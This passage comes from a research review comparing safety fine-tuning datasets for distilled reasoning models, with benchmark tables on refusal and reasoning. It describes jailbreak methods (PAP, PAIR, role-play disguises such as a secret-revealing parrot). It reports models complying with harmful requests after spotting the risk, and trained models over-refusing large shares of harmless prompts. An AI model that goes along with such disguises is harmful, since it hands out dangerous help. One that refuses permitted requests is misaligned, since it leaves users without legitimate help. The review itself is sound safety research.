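Smaller student models gained more. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models already behave more safely because of better pretraining and alignment. A simpler explanation is that all five models finished between 90% and 96%, so those that started higher had less room to improve. Alignment is also an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek built all five from base models and trained them on the same data.

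The average loss in reasoning was 1.1 points, and most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The 32B model lost two AIME problems but gained 7.4 points on HumanEval, while the 14B model lost 5.5 points on HumanEval. MMLU-Pro, which has 12,102 multiple-choice questions, is much less noisy. Its scores rose slightly for four models and fell by 1.3 points for the smallest. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a somewhat larger loss for the 8B model, from 67.7% to 64.5%, in a later retest with a different mix of reasoning tests. That loss is still far smaller than the drop Huang and colleagues saw after training on 1,000 identical short refusals.

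### How fair is the comparison with Instruct models?

DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B students from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, while the Instruct models they are compared with come from the general Qwen2.5 line. The students' low starting scores could partly reflect the mathematical pretraining. The two models in each comparison share a base model only at 8B, 14B and 32B, so only those gaps come entirely from what each developer did after pretraining.

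The size of the lead over the Instruct models also depends heavily on one test set, as the 32B results show.

| Test set | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | After STAR-1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 74.1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 102% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 106% |
| WildChat | 80.0% | 91.6% | 85.9% | 197% |
| WildJailbreak | 58.4% | 93.6% | 69.6% | 314% |

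On StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, the Instruct model was already near 100%, so STAR-1 could do little more than match it. WildJailbreak accounts for about three quarters of the overall lead, as it also does at 14B. At 8B, it accounts for about half, and most of the rest comes from WildChat. Without WildJailbreak, the share of the gap closed falls to 120% for the 8B model, 111% for the 14B and 112% for the 32B.

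The starting scores are uncertain, but this hardly affects the result on plain requests. Jiang and colleagues measured R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's safety rate on StrongREJECT at 50.5%, far below the 74.1% here. Using their figure would nearly double the gap between the distilled model and the Instruct model, but training would still close about 101% of it, because the trained model and the Instruct model both score almost 100%.

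The WildJailbreak results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues present WildJailbreak as a test on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, but it is also one of STAR-1's 18 sources. They removed training requests that closely matched test questions, but a student could still learn the general style of WildJailbreak's disguises from the remaining requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* had found that training on WildJailbreak helped much more on its own test prompts than on jailbreaks written by people. *STAR-S* (2026) provides some direct evidence that STAR-1's protection is uneven. It reports that 14B students trained on STAR-1 with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, remained weak against jailbreak prompts.

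When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on STAR-1's requests and answers, without the traces, its average safety rate rose from 85.0% to 97.7%. Measured against this improved model, STAR-1 closed 93% of the gap for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rather than 133%. The original share exceeded 100% because Meta's model had a weakness, mainly on WildJailbreak and WildChat, that the same small dataset could fix. A share above 100% is therefore not evidence that the distilled model received better safety training than Meta could provide.

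### Which examples work best

To find out why STAR-1 works, Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 7B students on several other datasets. One contained 1,000 examples from their pool of about 41,000, with an average GPT-4o score of 7.7, compared with 10 for STAR-1. They also used SafeChain, both in full and as a random sample of 1,000.

| Training data | 1.5B safety | 7B safety | 1.5B reasoning | 7B reasoning |
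|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% | 44.2% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% | 40.0% | 59.7% |
| Medium-scoring examples, 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3% | 93.3% | 43.0% | 57.4% |

Replacing medium-scoring examples with STAR-1's perfect-scoring ones raised safety by 14.3 points for the 1.5B model and 9.4 for the 7B. This comparison comes fairly close to changing only one factor, because both sets use the same teacher, policies and pool of requests, though the requests drawn from that pool differ. The score also combines three qualities, so a medium-scoring example might contain some harmful advice or only cite an irrelevant rule. The experiment supports strict filtering but doesn't show which kind of flaw makes the models less safe.

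A lack of hard cases is unlikely to be the main reason for SafeChain's modest results, at least on these tests. Tomar and colleagues criticize SafeChain's filter for leaving out hard cases, but STAR-1's filter probably discards many of them too. It kept 6% of the examples, compared with 80% for SafeChain's, and STAR-1 still produced much larger gains.

SafeChain did better in this retest than in the original experiment. With all 40,000 examples, the 7B model's StrongREJECT safety rate rose by 28.8 points, compared with 17.0 in Jiang and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues made five passes over the data by default, instead of two, which may explain some of the difference. The amount of data mattered surprisingly little. Going from 1,000 SafeChain examples to 40,000 raised average safety by only 5.2 points for the 1.5B model and 3.5 for the 7B, and the StrongREJECT scores fell slightly.

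STAR-1 beat the sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples by about 25 points on average. The difference was larger when In and colleagues compared 1,000 examples from each dataset. Their 7B student complied with 66.4% of harmful requests after training on SafeChain and 11.0% after training on STAR-1.

Wang and colleagues credit much of this advantage to reasoning based on explicit policies. Their experiment can't establish that, because STAR-1 and SafeChain differ in many ways at once:

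- R1 itself wrote STAR-1's responses, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote SafeChain's.
- STAR-1's requests come from 18 datasets, SafeChain's only from WildJailbreak.
- R1 had written policies in its prompt when it generated STAR-1's traces.
- SafeChain's traces are about three times as long, and its filter checks only whether the responses are safe.
- STAR-1 has only harmful requests, while more than half of SafeChain's are harmless.

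The last difference alone could matter a lot. A random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples contains only about 450 harmful requests, so a student trained on it sees fewer than half as many as one trained on STAR-1. The full SafeChain dataset has almost 18,000, so a shortage of harmful requests can't explain the full dataset's weaker results. But its 22,000 harmless examples train the student to keep helping, which may weaken the tendency to refuse.

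Testing the value of the policies would require R1 to answer the same 1,000 requests without the policies, followed by the same training on those answers. Testing the effect of the teacher would require a different model to answer the same requests with the same policies. A student may also learn more easily from text that resembles its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explores this possibility by rewriting STAR-1's traces to be closer to what the student would naturally write.

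STAR-1 seems to reduce the 7B model's reasoning ability more than SafeChain does, but most of that difference comes from three AIME problems. Without AIME, the 7B models trained on STAR-1 and the full SafeChain score within half a point of each other.

### Removing the traces

In a better-controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from STAR-1 and kept the requests and answers. They trained three distilled models and three Instruct models on each version. The table shows average safety rates on the same four test sets.

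| Model | Before training | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

All three distilled models were safer when their training data included the traces. But the answers alone produced 71% of the full gain for the 7B model and 87% for the 8B model, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that safety reasoning is necessary for training reasoning models is too strong for those two. Even without traces, the 8B model scored above Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's original 85.0%. Only the 1.5B model got most of its improvement from the traces.

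Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of traces to model size, arguing that larger models learn safe behavior more thoroughly in pretraining. But the benefit was 14.1 points for the 7B model and only 5.1 for the 8B, which is only slightly larger. The two models also come from different families, and the 7B has a mathematical base model, so either difference could matter as much as size.

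The traces may also help for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their reasoning. Distilled models normally write a trace before they answer. If a model still did so after training only on answers, the safety data would not have corrected its traces, and a harmful plan in a trace could carry over into the answer. Deleting the traces also removes much of the text the student learns from. A brief, formulaic trace might fix both problems. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the Tsinghua–Huawei study, found that short or template-based traces can make a model about as safe as long ones.

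The Instruct models, which normally answer without a trace, showed the opposite pattern. Training on answers alone raised their safety by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 10.7 when the traces were included. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning an unfamiliar style of reasoning may disrupt these models' existing safety training. Both kinds of model improved more in safety when the training data were in the format they already used.

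This experiment measured only safety, so it doesn't show whether the distilled models lost reasoning ability when trained without the traces, as Jiang and colleagues' models did after training on 40,000 ordinary answers.

### Over-refusal and a partial repair

STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, so it gives a student model no examples of how to respond to a harmless request that looks dangerous. As expected, when Wang and colleagues tested two models on XSTest, the models fully or partly refused some of the harmless prompts. Their average score on those prompts was 68.9%, with a full answer counted as one, a partial refusal as half and a full refusal as zero. The two appear to be the 7B and 8B models, since the other averages reported for the pair match theirs.

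In and colleagues measured a similar level of over-refusal in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which complied with 66.8% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on STAR-1. The 1.5B model's compliance fell from 98.8% to 34.0%. Its average safety rate of 90.3% is therefore much less impressive, because the model had learned to refuse most requests that resemble harmful ones, including harmless ones.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on STAR-1 that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The paper suggests that reasoning from external policies can make a model too cautious, but the lack of harmless training examples is an equally plausible cause. Jiang and colleagues trained models on WJ-40K, which includes many harmless requests. Those models became very safe on plain requests and still refused few harmless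 XSTest prompts. This comparison is only suggestive, because WJ-40K's responses were also written by a different model and included no reasoning traces.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of harmless examples directly. GPT-4o rewrote each of STAR-1's 1,000 requests as a harmless one with similar wording. Its prompt included an example that turned a question about breaking into a house into one about breaking into a locked spreadsheet. R1 then wrote a trace and an answer for each new request. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to help, and the group kept the 915 with perfect scores. They added 100, 500 or all 915 of them to STAR-1 and trained the two models again.

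| Average for the two models | STAR-1 alone | With harmless examples added |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest compliance | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Safety rate | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Reasoning | 56.3% | 57.2% |

The added examples eliminated a little under a third of the over-refusal but lowered safety by 3.7 points. If the two models are the 7B and 8B, the share of the gap closed falls from 134% to 123%, so they remain well ahead of the Instruct models on these safety tests. But Wang and colleagues give no XSTest scores for the Instruct models, so some of the remaining lead could come from refusing more of everything that sounds dangerous.

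It is unclear why compliance stayed so far below its original level when almost half of the training examples were now harmless. The one harmless example that Wang and colleagues print may help explain this. The user wants to email a boss a link with computer security tips, and R1 starts planning the email without considering any policy. If the other examples are similar, they teach the student to help when a request raises no suspicion, but give it little practice at noticing an alarming word, checking the rules and concluding that the request is fine, which is the skill that XSTest measures.

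Later papers do not always use the same version of the data. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, combines STAR-1 with its harmless set, for about 2,000 examples, and doubles the number of training passes. Its STAR-1 results therefore come from a different treatment than the one that produced the 40-point average gain.

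## RealSafe-R1: 15,000 refusals and a rise in refused harmless requests

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, created the training data for *RealSafe-R1* without the written policies that Wang and colleagues gave R1 to reason from. Their only instruction to R1 was to refuse when it detected a clear risk. They then trained the same five R1-Distill models that Wang and colleagues used, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 15,000 of the resulting refusals. The trained models almost never answered a plainly harmful request, but the two smallest also refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

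### Noticing a risk and answering anyway

Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1 often complies with a harmful request after discussing its risks in the reasoning trace. They infer that R1 already recognizes harm and lacks only clear instructions on how to respond. If so, R1 can write good safety traces when told to refuse, despite its poor safety record.

The paper's one example is not very convincing. A user wants to hold a large event without alerting law enforcement. R1's trace raises the possibility that the event is a protest in a country with restrictive laws and that some methods could be illegal, then ends with general advice about encrypted messaging and private invitations. Many people would consider that a reasonable answer.

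Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts through several reasoning models, using Llama Guard to judge the answers and a second model to judge whether the trace had identified a risk. The trace had identified one in 93.7% of R1's unsafe responses. In 57% of these cases, R1's reasoning then treated adding a warning as enough, and in 41% it rationalized the request as harmless.

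An instruction alone makes the student models comply with fewer harmful requests, but they still comply with just over half. In and colleagues began each prompt with a sentence telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Without any training, average compliance on two sets of harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8B Llama model.

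### Building the data without policies

Zhang and colleagues collected direct harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a labeled safety dataset, and jailbreak prompts from JailbreakV-28k. They gave each one to R1 and told it to watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking. R1 was told to refuse clearly, with words like "sorry", if a risk was "very apparent", and otherwise to do what the user asked. The group discarded every response that lacked an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreak prompts. The paper doesn't report how many responses they discarded, so readers can't tell how often R1 obeyed the instruction.

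The group had also tried giving R1 safety policies for different categories of harm, as OpenAI does in *Deliberative Alignment*. R1 sometimes avoided the stricter policies by reasoning that a request belonged in a category with looser rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose requests that no reasonable policy would allow and required a refusal every time.

In STAR-1's procedure, GPT-4o assigns the categories beforehand, so R1 has much less room to pick a convenient one. STAR-1's policies also allow safe partial answers, which RealSafe's data lack. Zhang and colleagues include the question "What are ways of executing a person?" among their successes. The original 32B model began listing methods that states have used, and the trained model refused. The question has an ordinary factual answer, so the refusal is a doubtful improvement.

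Each student trained briefly, making one pass over the 15,000 examples in batches of 128. This took about 117 parameter updates, compared with 40 for STAR-1.

### Results on harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on StrongREJECT requests, both stated plainly and reworded by two attacks, PAP and PAIR. PAP rewords a request persuasively, in this case by misrepresenting its purpose. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request repeatedly, using the target's responses to improve each attempt.

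The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after training, not attack success rates. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the test. Under its rubric, a judge model records whether the response is a refusal and rates how convincing and specific it is. A refusal scores 0, and a fully convincing and specific answer scores 1.

| Model | Plain requests | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
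| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.48 → 0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 0.72 → 0.15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.73 → 0.27 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba, for comparison) | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

All five models reached 0.00 on plain requests. PAIR remained fairly effective against the larger ones, although the 32B model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The refusal rates in the group's model card, *RealSafe-R1-7B*, are consistent with these results, rising from 55.1% to 99.8% on plain requests and from 30.4% to 89.9% under PAIR.

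The models did less well on 254 harmful prompts from real conversations in WildChat. The 32B model fully refused 67.8% of them, up from 49.6%, but still fully complied with 31.8%. A perfect score is easier to get on StrongREJECT because its requests are much blunter than many that people actually type.

### Mathematics and coding

*RealSafe-R1* claims in its abstract that the method preserves reasoning ability. That is roughly right, with some losses. These are accuracy scores in percent, before and after training.

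| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 93.7 → 94.9 | 91.3 → 91.7 | 94.9 → 95.9 | 95.9 → 95.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 31.0 → 25.3 | 62.2 → 59.1 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 66.7 → 71.4 | 73.6 → 70.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 33.7 → 33.3 | 47.9 → 49.3 | 46.5 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 59.3 | 61.5 → 61.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.1 → 10.2 | 34.3 → 30.7 | 33.1 → 30.1 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 53.0 → 52.4 |
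| TruthfulQA | 26.8 → 29.9 | 38.5 → 45.8 | 50.8 → 57.2 | 59.8 → 67.0 | 64.3 → 71.9 |

The paper's overall averages include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores rose by 3 to 8 points, offsetting losses on other benchmarks. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points at every model size except 14B.

AIME scores fell at three sizes, stayed level at one and rose at one, which is about what noise would produce on such a small test. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell at all five sizes, by the equivalent of one to six of its 166 problems. The model card reports a separate set of scores, in which the 7B model shows almost the same coding loss (38.2% to 34.7%) but its AIME score rises. A small loss in programming therefore seems real, but the evidence for a loss in mathematics is weak.

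These losses are minor compared with the damage that Huang and colleagues' short refusals did to reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small losses to R1 having written the traces, which keeps the new data close to what the students had already learned to write. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train on traces from any other source.

### Refusing harmless requests

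The results on XSTest are much less favorable. The table shows the share of harmless prompts and the share of unsafe prompts that each model refused outright. The last column is the unsafe share minus the harmless share, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
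| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.0% → 72.0% | 35.5% → 85.5% | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.4% → 88.8% | 35.5% → 98.0% | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.8% → 35.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.8% → 23.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.8% → 18.8% | 26.5% → 81.0% | 21.7 → 62.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.8% | 57.0% | 54.2 |

The 7B model went from refusing 21 of the 250 harmless prompts to refusing 222. Even the 32B model, which did best, refused almost four times as many as before. Zhang and colleagues call this "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs". For comparison, Meta's Llama 2, an earlier model with a reputation for excessive caution, refused 14% of XSTest's safe prompts without its system prompt, according to Bocconi University. The model card for the 7B version reports only the gains and gives no over-refusal figure.

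The three larger models became much better at separating unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The two smallest became worse at it, so their high safety scores mostly reflect a general readiness to refuse. Size probably matters, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the 7B model refused more harmless prompts than the 1.5B. Both small models also have mathematics-specialized base models, which may have left them with less general knowledge for judging what a request means.

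Over-refusal also makes the PAIR results harder to interpret. The 1.5B and 7B models withstood the attack best, with scores of 0.02 and 0.11, but a model that refuses most requests that sound dangerous will also refuse most jailbreak attempts, whether or not it can distinguish them from harmless requests.

### The comparison with SafeChain

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 8B model that Jiang and colleagues had trained on SafeChain. All three versions below started as R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

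| Test | Original | SafeChain | RealSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score, plain requests | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT score, PAIR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 24.5% | 25.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 6.8% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.6% | 40.5% | 50.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.1% | 31.9% | 30.1% |

The group concludes that RealSafe offers the more balanced trade-off. In discussing the comparison, it cites the refusal rates on unsafe prompts but omits the results on harmless ones, where SafeChain refused one prompt and RealSafe refused 89. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that SafeChain led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. RealSafe is the better choice for someone who cares only about blocking harmful requests. SafeChain made the model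 slightly more willing to help but otherwise hardly changed what it refused.

### Why training only on refusals has this effect

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the over-refusal comes from the lack of harmless requests in their data. The training objective makes this easy to see. For N harmful requests x, each paired with a response y that ends in a refusal, SFT minimizes

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(y | x)

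This sum includes no harmless requests, so a model can achieve a low loss whether it refuses only harmful requests or refuses everything, and training does not favor the more selective model. R1's instruction included a rule to help when there is no clear risk, but the students' training data contained no examples of R1 applying it.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses similar harmless ones. They took a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote the training requests to make them harmless, turning a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening it legally. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and all of them afterwards. When the training data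 also included ordinary harmless instructions, the model still refused 71.4%. It had apparently learned to associate refusal with everything in the harmful requests, including harmless details such as the filing cabinet. It wasn't a reasoning model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to R1-Distill.

A more mathematical account comes from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Take a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. A small training step on harmful examples changes the model's preference for refusing it, measured as log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer), by approximately

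η × ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harmful⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g_harmful is the average gradient of the loss on the harmful examples. g_refuse and g_help are the gradients from training the model to refuse the harmless request or to answer it. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is larger when two gradients point in similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from different harmful examples were similar, so their effects add up. They also resembled g_refuse more than g_help, which makes the expression positive. Each step on harmful examples then pushes the model toward refusing the harmless request too, unless something in the data counteracts this.

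The 7B RealSafe model refused 88.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts but still solved 94.9% of MATH-500 problems. The refusals spread mainly to requests with alarming words, a pattern that *XSTest* (2023) calls lexical overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the 32B model refuses to explain how best to "execute a risky plan".

Adding a small number of harmless examples may prevent most of this over-refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* used the same instruction with a smaller dataset, added 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and reports over-refusal of only about 5%.

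### Safety scores that ignore harmless requests

All five RealSafe models score perfectly on plain StrongREJECT requests, but so would a model that refused everything. For that reason, *PsychoSafe* (2026) pairs SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests, with XSTest. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. After training on STAR-1, the model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

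The share of a model's XSTest refusals that were for unsafe prompts puts both errors on the same scale. For the original 7B model, the share was 77%. After RealSafe training it was 47%, barely above the 44% that a model would get by refusing all 450 prompts. For the 32B model, the share fell only from 82% to 78%, even though the trained model refused three times as many unsafe prompts.

This changes the comparison between developers. RealSafe's data closed 119% of the gap between DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on plain StrongREJECT requests, and 179% on XSTest's unsafe prompts. But QwQ refused more than twice as many unsafe prompts as DeepSeek's original model while also refusing fewer harmless ones. After training on RealSafe's data, DeepSeek's model refused many more unsafe prompts than QwQ, but also nearly seven times as many harmless ones.

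## The Tsinghua–Huawei study: same requests, different reasoning traces

SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, comes much closer to changing one thing at a time. The researchers kept the pool of harmful requests, the safety filter and the number of examples the same, and varied the type of response. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best response type cut the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 4.0%, while the worst left it unchanged.

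### Six sets of responses

The group put each of 200 harmful questions from HarmBench into 20 human-written jailbreak templates, producing 4,000 disguised requests. It then collected six types of response and removed unsafe ones using ReasoningShield, a classifier that evaluates both the reasoning trace and the answer. The group randomly selected 1,000 of the remaining examples for each type. It added 100 harmless XSTest prompts, answered by R1, to limit over-refusal.

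| Training set | Writer | What the writer was told | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | R1 | Nothing beyond the request | 566 |
| RealSafe | R1 | Watch for risks, and refuse if they are very apparent | 435 |
| Improved | R1 | Refuse harmful requests at once, without considering alternatives | 397 |
| Short | GPT-4o | Think briefly about safety, then answer or refuse | 155 |
| Template | GPT-4o | Check the request against eight categories of harm | 176 |
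| No CoT | None | An empty trace and one fixed sentence of refusal | 17 |

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. The RealSafe instruction is the one Zhang and colleagues wrote for RealSafe-R1.

The control is imperfect. Each set is drawn separately from the responses that passed the filter, so two sets can contain different requests from the same pool. GPT-4o also replaced R1 as the teacher for the two brief formats. The cleanest comparison is between Default, RealSafe and Improved, because R1 wrote all three and only its instructions changed.

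The students were three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in April 2025. The group tested them on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, first as plain requests and then under the PAP and PAIR attacks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The test requests and attacks came from different sources than the training requests, so a good score is better evidence of general resistance than SafeChain's results on WildJailbreak.

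### Results

The table shows attack success rates averaged over plain requests, PAP and PAIR.

| Training set | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Default | 38.0% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| RealSafe | 14.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Improved | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
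| Template | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| No CoT | 63.3% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 1.3% |

Default traces helped the three R1-Distill models mainly with plain requests, where their average attack success rate fell from 47.3% to 11.3%. Under PAIR, it fell only from 70.7% to 54.0%. Every Default example had passed a filter built for reasoning models, so selecting safe responses was not enough to protect the models against PAIR.

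The paper's headline result is a fall in the average rate under PAIR across all four models, from 63.0% after training on Default traces to 13.0% after training on Improved traces. This understates the full effect of the training, because the untreated models averaged 76.0%. Most of the fall from 63.0% came from the RealSafe instruction, which brought the average down to 26.0%, and the stricter Improved instruction halved that.

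Each attack was tested with 50 requests, so one response changes its score by two percentage points. After Improved training, the 7B model's 12% under PAIR means six attacks succeeded, and given sampling error, the true rate could be about 6% to 24%. The evidence that Improved is safer than RealSafe is stronger, because the difference appears in all four models. Across them, Improved produced 34 unsafe responses out of 600, compared with 69 for RealSafe. The differences between Improved, Short and Template are mostly too small to rank them. For the 7B model, they produced 10, 11 and 6 unsafe responses out of 150, respectively.

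The group does not report repeating the attacks, even though PAIR's attacking model samples its prompts at random and adapts them to each target. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own experiments, where 100 answers to each request counted as one trial because the full attack was not rerun.

### Risky patterns in traces that look safe

To find out why Default traces helped so little, the group read them and identified five patterns:

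- In a trace that lacks safety awareness, R1 plans its response without recognizing that the request is harmful.
- In strong vacillation, R1 sees the harm but wavers over whether to provide what the user is ultimately after.
- In weak vacillation, R1 rejects the harmful part of the request but wavers over whether to go along with its framing, such as a role the user wants it to play.
- Harmful additions are useful details that R1 mentions while deciding what to do.
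- In reasoning–answer inconsistency, R1 decides in its trace to refuse and then complies in its answer.

OpenAI's o3 labeled the patterns in the full set of traces. ReasoningShield had removed most examples of the other four patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%. Such traces contain no harmful information and usually lead to a harmless answer, so a safety filter is unlikely to reject them.

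Suppose, for example, that a model must not reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks it to play a parrot that repeats every secret it hears, then asks the parrot who the murderer is. In a trace with weak vacillation, the model quickly concludes that it can't name the murderer but keeps planning the performance, in which the parrot should squawk, boast that it knows the answer and perhaps drop a hint that gives nothing away. The final answer is safe. In a trace without vacillation, the model would treat the parrot as a way of getting at the ending and decline without playing the part.

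A student model trained on the first kind of trace learns to keep going along with the disguise after deciding to refuse. In a later conversation, it may stay in character and name the murderer. Jailbreak prompts rely heavily on such disguises, which may explain why Default traces protected so little against them.

The group tested this explanation on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with three training sets of 250 examples each. The first contained Default traces that had passed the filter, and produced an attack success rate of 45%. The second excluded traces with any of the four patterns other than weak vacillation, which brought no improvement. The third excluded weak vacillation as well, and the rate fell to 21%.

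This is good evidence that weak vacillation matters, but no training set removed it alone, so the other patterns could still do harm once it is gone. The requests may also have changed along with the traces. A model can only waver over a role if the prompt asks it to play one, so the cleanest examples may come more often from simpler jailbreaks. Having R1 rewrite the same 250 responses without the wavering would have kept the requests the same.

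Filtering out every risky trace would also leave only 6.6% of the original data, so the group changed R1's instructions instead. The Improved instruction tells R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately in both the trace and the answer, even if the user presents them as fiction. R1 must not look for another way to fulfill the request or follow any further instructions in it. If R1 concludes in the trace that it should refuse, it must begin the answer with "Sorry", a rule meant to reduce inconsistency.

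R1 did not always comply with harmful requests. In one of the paper's Improved examples, the user asks how to make a poison and wants the reply to begin with a villain's laugh. R1 decides to refuse but still plans to start with the laugh, which is weak vacillation by the paper's definition. The trained models made a related mistake under PAIR. One Improved model correctly reasoned that it should refuse and apologized, but then began a guide to fraud in the same answer.

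*AdvChain* (2025) proposes a very different remedy, deliberately including mistakes and their corrections in the training traces. In some traces, the model begins to rationalize a harmful request and then corrects itself. In others, it becomes too suspicious of a harmless request and then recovers. If this works, the problem with weak vacillation may be that the trace never resolves it, and the wavering itself could be useful practice. The Tsinghua–Huawei experiment can't show whether the problem is the wavering or the missing correction, because it has no set in which R1 wavers and then corrects itself.

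### Short traces, checklists and empty traces

The group then asked whether long reasoning was necessary. In the Short set, GPT-4o's traces usually identify what the user wants, note the harm and decide to refuse. In the Template set, GPT-4o goes through eight categories, including violence, self-harm, privacy and misinformation, and writes yes or no for each. A question about protecting one's privacy online gets eight no's and then a full answer.

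Both formats made the models about as safe as the much longer Improved traces did. The group found that long and short traces have much the same structure, but R1 sometimes adds considerations that don't help, such as whether the user might only be curious. Identifying the harm and acting on it seems to matter more for refusing these kinds of requests than reasoning about it at length.

This also limits how much of the improvement can be attributed to the teacher's reasoning ability. GPT-4o is not a long-reasoning model, yet the four students trained on its Short traces had an average attack success rate of 6.8%, compared with 40.8% for R1's Default traces and 5.7% for R1's traces with the Improved instruction. A good instruction made a much larger difference than the choice between these two teachers, although changing the teacher also changed the format.

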